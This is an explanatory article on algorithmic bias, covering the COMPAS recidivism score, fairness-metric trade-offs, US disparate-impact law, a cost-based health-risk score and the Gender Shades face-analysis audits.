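# How biased data and commercial pressure distort AI systems, and what governance can do about it

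## How data, goals and revenue shape what an AI system does

Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in the output of a computer system that scores, ranks or sorts people. Judges, employers, banks and insurers use such systems to help decide whom to release before trial, whom to interview, and whose loan or treatment to approve. Most newer systems use machine learning. They derive their rules from past examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer, so they reproduce any flaws in those examples.

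Commercial incentives also cause problems, because what earns money for the companies that build these systems (developers) or the organisations that use them on people (deployers) may be bad for those people. Biased data and commercial incentives tend to make each other worse. For example, a company picks something convenient to measure, the data record it unevenly across groups, and the people who could fix this have little reason to look for it.

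### One risk score, from design to courtroom

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the court used mainly to decide whether to release them before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, examined the score in 2016, and its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* documents most of the choices behind that analysis.

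A judge wants to know whether it is safe to release someone. Software needs a defined event to predict, so Northpointe chose a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. That score counts shoplifting and armed robbery alike, though a separate score covers violence.

What an AI system does also depends on whose records it learns from. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) trace where harm can enter at each stage of building a system. They note that data representative of Boston may not fit Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Pooling data from different groups also causes problems. Among people COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

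The label, the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict, is harder to get right than it looks. Databases record who is arrested, not who commits crimes, and Northpointe itself defined reoffending as a fingerprintable arrest with a charge and a filing. The same conduct produces more arrests in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily.

Training then adjusts the rule to make some quantity, the objective, as large or as small as possible. The objective is usually an average over everyone, which can look fine even when a small group fares badly. It may also treat holding a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one as equally bad mistakes. Northpointe reported the accuracy of its score as concordance, roughly the chance that the score ranks the riskier of two defendants higher. Northpointe's figure was 68 per cent and ProPublica measured 63.6 per cent, while random ranking would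 give 50 per cent.

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Where to set the thresholds depends on which errors matter more, and data can't settle that. Suresh and Guttag suggest that police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while the communities they police may care most about avoiding wrong flags.

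Courts have used risk scores for purposes they were not designed for, such as setting the length of a sentence, and judges may interpret a score in ways that no laboratory test anticipated. There was little monitoring. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 risk instruments in 2013 and found that in most cases only one or two American studies had examined an instrument's validity, and that its own developers had often conducted them. ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people through a public-records request, and chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

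### Missing people, wrong labels and accurate records

The term "biased data" is too vague to show how to fix a problem. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rarely rates women as suitable. Collecting more women's records doesn't help him, because the problem lies in the assessors' ratings, which the new records also contain.

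The smile detector suffered from sampling bias, meaning that some groups were scarce or missing in the training data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, took about 45 per cent of its images from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Systems trained on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. This can happen even when the sample matches the population perfectly. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the sample will hold few examples of it, so the rule the system learns for that group will be less reliable. The right remedy is to collect more data on the group.

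The hiring model suffered from label bias, where a label measures what it is meant to measure less accurately for one group than for another. More data averages out random error in a label, but only a better label reduces error that differs by group. For example, when a condition shows itself through self-reported pain, doctors more often misdiagnose women or fail to diagnose them, so using diagnosis as the label for having the condition is less accurate for women than for men. A hospital score that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness had the same fault. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) cites that score as a prominent example.

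Some data are accurate but reflect past discrimination or disadvantage, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. In 2018, for example, women led 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that showed 5 per cent women would have been accurate. Google chose to show more. Collecting more data or labelling it better does not remove historical bias. Whether it counts as bias is a moral question that statistics will not resolve, because the answer depends on a prior view of the world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines bias as a dependence on a sensitive trait that in principle should not exist, and acknowledges that someone who takes recorded differences at face value will see legitimate grounds for unequal treatment.

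Real systems combine these faults. Black defendants in Broward County had more recorded rearrests than white defendants. Heavier policing would produce that gap, and so would a history that left poorer neighbourhoods with more crime. Arrest records alone are not enough to distinguish between these causes.

### Measuring unfairness, and why the measures collide

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone flagged. The applicants fall into two groups of 1,000 each. Half of group A would default, compared with a fifth of group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the model flags 80 per cent of those who would default, and 80 per cent of those it flags would default.

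| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Defaulters missed | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Repayers approved | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, here a loan. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for group A is 50 over 80, or 0.625. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it misses (20 per cent in both groups). Calibration means that a score has the same meaning for everyone, so that the same fraction of applicants with a score of 7 default in each group. Predictive parity,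 a related measure, applies only to the flags and means that they are correct equally often in both groups, as they are here.

So the bank can truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and that it catches defaulters equally well, even though creditworthy members of group A are four times as likely as those in the other group to be refused by mistake.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is forced. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are right, and FNR for the false negative rate. Among N people, the system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the trait gives

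false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A that is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate.

Making the two groups' false positive rates equal would worsen another measure. To bring group A's rate down to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of its flags right, the bank could catch only 100 of A's 500 defaulters. It could instead let group B's rate rise to 20 per cent, but group B would then have 160 wrong flags and 160 right ones, so a flag there would be right only half the time.

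The formula came out of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica had followed 7,214 defendants for two years, counting medium and high scores together as higher-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe replied that its higher-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups, and ProPublica's own tables support this. Of the defendants rated higher-risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right. Because recorded reoffending was 51 per cent among Black defendants and 39 per cent among white defendants, equally reliable ratings meant that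 at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score can be calibrated in both groups, and also have the same average for reoffenders in each group and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group, only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. This holds whether a machine or a panel of judges assigns the scores.

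These theorems still leave room for improvement, although people sometimes take them to mean that nothing can be done. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that if small gaps are tolerated, many models come close to satisfying the conflicting measures together, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, suppose that at the COMPAS base rates the score caught 60 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and that 64 per cent of the Black defendants and 58 per cent of the white defendants it flagged went on to reoffend. The false positive rates would then be about 35 and 28 per cent, a gap of 7 points compared with the 21 ProPublica found. The available data may not support such a score, which would probably need different thresholds for each race.

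A deeper problem is that every number above treats an arrest as a crime. If arrest data are biased, so are the base rates behind the conflict. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) find that the COMPAS data are racially biased, that models such as COMPAS make the bias worse, and that imposing fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data also inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This distorts estimates of how reliable the flags are but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction.

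*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify an algorithm as fair. Someone has to choose which errors to care about, and that person usually works for the developer or the deployer.

### Who pays, who gets judged and who can see it

Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe*, observes that what people can measure is rarely what they value. A bank wants to lend responsibly, but its model estimates the chance of default. An insurer wants to find fraud, but its model measures how closely a claim resembles earlier ones labelled suspicious. Revenue widens this gap because a company will work hardest to improve the measure that earns it money. Commercial distortion is the gap between the measures a company earns money from and what is good for the user or the person judged, and it can arise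 without bad intentions. Most of these systems involve what economists call moral hazard, in which someone takes risks because others bear part of the consequences.

The gap between a company's interests and those of the people its AI system affects depends a good deal on who pays. Chatbot subscribers can cancel, which keeps the company's interests fairly close to theirs, though an answer that pleases them at the time may still be a poor one. Often someone else pays. Employers buy the software that rates applicants, and advertisers fund free services, now including chatbots. Some people do not even know that the system affecting them exists. Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, notes that platforms can draw conclusions about people who never signed up by studying similar people who did. Consent offers little protection in such cases because people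 cannot agree to an inference they cannot foresee.

The customers for COMPAS were mainly judges, but its errors fell on defendants. When ProPublica pressed Northpointe on the tool's wrong predictions, the company called them of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". That answer is defensible from the customer's side, because a judge who sees a flag while deciding a case wants to know how often flags are right. Defendants who would not have reoffended want to know how often people like them get flagged, but they were not Northpointe's customers.

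One serious argument is that markets correct bias without outside help. A lender that overestimates the risk of one group turns away good customers, and a rival can sign them up. An employer whose software rejects able people ends up with weaker staff than its competitors. Public exposure of bias also costs companies money. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) describes how scandals and criticism pushed the big platform companies to publish ethical commitments and fund research on fairness. Slee adds that the technical approach suited these companies because published standards protect them against later accusations, and expensive standards keep smaller rivals out. Even so, the pressure produced real work.

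Competition can correct biased systems only if the people harmed can take their business elsewhere and somebody notices the harm. A defendant cannot choose another court's software. A rejected job applicant cannot see a pattern from a single rejection, and the employer learns how its recruits perform but nothing about the people it turned down, so its results don't reveal mistaken rejections. Slee grants that outside investigations and audits have found faults that companies' internal efforts missed. Competition also gives companies no reason to fix a biased prediction that is commercially correct. If an insurer's model accurately forecasts the insurer's own costs, no rival gains by pointing out that it forecasts patients' needs badly.

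### Judging by intent or by outcome

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, as amended in 1991, covers disparate impact. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report (Knappenberger, 2026), describes the traditional test. The plaintiff must first show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate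 business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, supports applying this test to AI. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, argues that automated screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Intent is then hard to find because there may be none. The legal question for any screening device, in her words, is "does it actually measure what the job requires?", which is nearly the same question that label bias raises.

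The US Justice Department took the opposite view in June 2026, in an opinion that declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. According to Manatt's *DOJ*, the department reasoned that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that employers who fear liability for unequal numbers will be tempted to hire by race to even them out. The department would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity.

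The objection has some force for AI in particular. One standard technical fix sets a different threshold for each group, which is unequal treatment on its face. A gap in selection rates alone also does not show whether the cause is a bad label or a real difference in qualifications. But the traditional test has never relied on the gap alone; its later steps are for deciding whether the gap is justified. An intent standard would miss most of what this kind of software gets wrong, because a developer can pick a convenient label without intending to discriminate.

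The opinion binds only the EEOC; it is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. Private and state-law claims can still be brought, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Federal agencies, however, are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned such cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported, and by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion has also made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their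 hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

### The available remedies

When a system does harm, the developer can blame the deployer's use of it, the deployer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the training data. Cofone compares the legal position to driving. Drivers must obey speed limits, and they can still owe damages for a crash that broke no traffic rule. Data law mostly has the speed limits. Governments, companies and outsiders have tried or proposed seven kinds of remedy:

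- Audits: the owner, a paid auditor or an outsider runs a structured test of how the system behaves.
- Disclosure: the developer or deployer publishes facts about the system, for example in a "model card" that reports its performance for each subgroup.
- Impact assessments: the developer or deployer writes down, before or during use, whom the system may harm and how it will prevent that.
- Liability: people whom the system harmed can sue, and whoever is responsible pays.
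- Bans and duties: a law forbids certain uses outright or obliges companies to take particular precautions.
- Public purchasing: government bodies buy only systems that meet conditions they have set.
- Company structure: a company's charter or ownership limits how far its directors may put profit ahead of a stated public purpose.

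## A health-risk score that measured cost instead of illness

Hospitals record both what a patient's treatment costs and how ill the patient is, so researchers can check whether a health-risk score reflects illness. Nobody could check the arrest data behind COMPAS in this way, because there was no record of who had really committed crimes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used hospital records to examine a commercial score that American health systems relied on to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the score predicted spending, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

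The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and more primary-care visits, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes. Nurses and appointments are expensive, so a health system can offer them to only a few patients. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* (2019), health systems used this score for about 100 million people.

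### Comparing patients with the same score

The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were primary-care patients in risk-based contracts, under which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients' care costs. All were insured, 71 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

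The software ranked patients using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed their age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary-care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

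At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using clinical trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the blood-pressure gap implies a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality and the diabetes gap a 30 per cent difference.

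To see what this meant for enrolment, the researchers simulated a list without the disparity. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

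The 46.5 per cent figure comes from a simulation that used illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict. No real score has that information in advance, so the figure indicates how large the disparity was, but a better score would not necessarily reach it.

A check of selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients contributed 12 per cent of the yearly records in the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so the score selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. On an impact ratio, White patients would have looked like the disadvantaged group. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the score only partly reflected this difference.

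### Why the score looked sound

The score was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for economics students at MIT, Autor (2025) presents this as a puzzle. Race is not an input, patients with identical histories get identical scores, and the score is calibrated. As a hint, he suggests asking what the score predicts.

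At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Holding the specific illnesses constant, the gap was still $1,144. Write R for the score, C for next year's cost and H for illness, and let E[C | R, group] be the average cost of a group's members who have score R. The data showed

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White].

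If health systems spend less on one group than on others at every level of illness, members of that group who cost as much as other patients must, on average, be sicker. Given this spending gap, predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

In a hypothetical example, Anna, who is White, and Brenda, who is Black, each have four chronic conditions. Anna sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 a year per condition. Brenda misses appointments because she can't easily get time off work, so her care costs $2,000 per condition. From last year's bills, the software predicts $12,000 for Anna and $8,000 for Brenda, and both predictions prove correct. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, Anna gets a nurse and Brenda doesn't. Brenda would need a fifth condition to qualify. If the software had predicted the number of conditions instead, the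 two women would have had the same score.

The real spending gap has several possible causes. Even people with insurance may lack transport, child care or a nearby doctor, and poor people are more likely to lack them. Discrimination and distrust may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients had lower costs than White patients for specialists and planned hospital surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if their treatment often came late.

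### Was it profit or habit?

Cost is a convenient label because an insurer already has a dollar figure for every patient whose bills it pays. Illness has no single agreed measure, and the evidence for it is scattered across diagnoses, test results and doctors' notes. Cost also matters to the software's customers, because insurers pay the bills and hospitals in risk-based contracts can lose money when the bills are high. The care programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose.

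Profit does not fully explain the choice to predict cost, because non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar scores. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who wanted to do well in that comparison had to predict cost.

Even for saving money, avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, are a better label than total cost. Care management tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home, and where it saves money, it does so by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. The researchers tested a model trained on avoidable costs, and it found more of those costs while also selecting more Black patients. The industry's choice of total cost looks more like habit than greed, since predicting avoidable costs seems to serve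 its own interests better.

The habit of using spending to measure illness has commercial origins. Claims data exist because insurers need to pay bills, and people who work with these data all day come to treat spending as the natural measure of how sick a patient is. Commercial incentives also help explain why the fault lasted, since the cost forecasts were accurate and customers had no reason to complain.

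### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and again none used race as an input. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
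|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for the programme. The patients selected by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for those selected by total cost. But their share of avoidable costs was almost the same, so a payer would have given up very little of the programme's potential savings.

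Doctors' judgement corrected hardly any of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. That difference could be due to chance (the researchers report P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. Having a human make the final decision is a common safeguard for systems like this, but here it corrected much less of the bias than a new label would have.

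The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which they did not name, only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

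### How far the result reaches

The 84 per cent describes how a new score would have ranked patients in past data. Nobody has shown that using the new score changed which patients got a nurse or whether patients stayed out of hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were still working with the manufacturer, without pay, and hoped to see the improvements in a future version. There seems to be no public evidence that the company released such a version, or that its competitors changed their labels. Such products are proprietary, but the researchers had unusual access to this one's inputs, outputs and objective.

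One hospital and one product are also a narrow base for claims about a whole industry. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the concern about using one hospital, at least for people with commercial insurance. Studying one product is the more serious limitation. Other scores used the same label, so they probably had the same kind of bias, but its size would depend on their inputs and on how unequal spending was among their patients. The main analysis also left out other racial groups, and people without insurance, for whom the gap between need and spending may well be wider.

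Counting chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it probably also understates Black patients' illness. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker. A more basic problem is that using any version of the score assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. An extra nurse may not help some very sick people, while others with fewer conditions might gain a lot. Testing that assumption would require evidence of how the programme affects different kinds of patients, which predictions of cost or illness do not provide.

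### Finding bad labels earlier

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they thought to compare cost with illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for spotting labels with this kind of fault in a small sample before anyone trains a full model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then rebuilds them. AEquity tracks how the rebuilding error falls as the network gets more records from one group, and uses that curve to estimate how many examples the group requires. If a label such as "high cost" picks out the same kind of patient in two groups, their estimates should be close.

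One analysis of the health-cost case used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to estimate how many examples Black and White patients each required. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the estimate for one group was about 1.4 times that for the other (a difference of 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). The difference was also significant when the label was avoidable cost, but it was indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. A conventional comparison of accuracy would not have revealed this difference between the labels, because models predict all three about equally well.

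This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which label should perform best. Similarity between groups is also an imperfect guide to a label's quality. A label that measured need equally badly for everyone could pass, and a good label could fail if two equally needy groups tended to have different illnesses. Among low-risk patients, all three labels showed significant differences, though the smallest was for chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify what causes a bias. They also applied it to a national health survey, where it flagged a previously unreported problem. Death within one year differed more between Black and White people, on the method's scale, than death within five years, which suggests that the longer period makes a better label. For a hospital, AEquity is probably most useful as an inexpensive warning to check the medical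 records.

### The federal rule on decision tools

Since May 2025, American hospitals have had a legal duty to look for this kind of problem. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulations in the Federal Register (2024) cover "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. ADA News' *New federal rules on nondiscrimination in health care* summarises the duty as taking steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using clinical algorithms and AI.

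According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the definition covers software and even triage flowcharts. It includes tools that assess patients' health or determine who is eligible for certain care, as long as they relate to clinical decisions. A score that selects patients for care management seems to qualify.

The duty has applied since 1 May 2025 to organisations that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals that take Medicare payments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). A hospital must therefore look for a fault that its vendor may have introduced. It can do this without the vendor's help, because it needs only the scores and its own records to compare how ill patients with equal scores are. Replacing the label is usually up to the vendor.

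The section on decision tools remains in force, although a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the 2024 rule in October 2025. The court struck them down only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), which lists the affected provisions, the rest of the rule still applies.

It is less clear whether the rule still covers a case like this one. In July 2026 HHS, the federal health department, ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, and applies only to Title VI. Section 1557 is a separate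 law, but Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Congress modelled it on Title VI's disparate-impact test, so a department that has abandoned the test under Title VI may not want to apply it under section 1557. A guide from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, calls revisions to the section 1557 regulations inevitable.

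HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. The cost score would probably not count as intentional discrimination, because its manufacturer had picked the industry's usual label.

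## Face recognition errors and the audits that exposed them

The health-risk score went wrong because of its label, whereas the main weakness of face-analysis software was probably sampling bias. Researchers tested the software on photo collections that included few dark-skinned women, and the companies that sold it had probably trained it on similar collections.

A skewed test set also hides the errors that skewed training data cause. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs, was long the standard test of face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the set was 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent White. A system could score 97 per cent on it and still do badly on the groups it underrepresents.

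### A balanced set of faces

Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru, then at Microsoft, built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which together cover a wide range of skin colours and have many women in parliament. A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They used skin type instead of race because people in one racial category can look very different, and the categories vary between countries.

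Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new set, compared with 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, a test set that the US government released in 2015 and intended to be geographically diverse.

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Each product classified the faces as male or female. The table gives the percentage that each misclassified.

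| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Microsoft could have advertised its product as nearly 94 per cent accurate, even though it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Separate results for sex and skin type would also have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

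The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in quality to the European ones and included people of every skin type. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this group were on darker-skinned women.

Sampling bias is the likely cause, but the audit could not confirm it because none of the companies described its training data. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour cannot be the whole explanation. Facial shape, or local differences in how women present themselves, may also have mattered. The portraits were well lit and mostly taken face-on, so the products probably made more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

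### What publicity achieved

Naming a company in public is a cheap remedy that needs no new law, but people rarely check whether it works. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked by retesting the three products on the same portraits in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Given their original error rates, none can still have been wrong about more than roughly 17 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the audit had not named, was wrong about 31.37 per cent of them and had an overall error rate of 8.66 per cent. Kairos, also not named, was wrong about 22.50 per cent of them and had an overall error rate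 of 6.60 per cent.

These figures do not prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru had also picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI, and such companies might have updated their products anyway. A company could also have tuned its software to the portraits, which were publicly available, without improving as much on other faces.

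Still, publicity probably caused much of the improvement. All three companies improved most on the group that the audit had singled out. The speed of the change also suggests that the problem had not been technically hard, and that the companies had not looked for it or had not made it a priority. Exposing some companies evidently did not fix the industry, since Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit, but their products still had large gaps a year or more after the original tests.

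### Matching a face to an identity

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female without identifying the person. Face recognition compares faces to establish identity. It may check one face against one stored photograph, as when a phone unlocks, or search a whole database for an unknown person, as the police do. The *Gender Shades* results therefore do not show how often police software picks out the wrong person, a question Buolamwini and Gebru left to later research.

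*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined differences in face recognition accuracy between demographic groups for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST reported that accuracy varied widely by age, sex, and race or country of birth, and that most algorithms matched photographs of some groups better than others. In its announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), NIST stressed that the results depended on the algorithm, its use and the images it received. A buyer therefore needs test results for the specific product and intended use.

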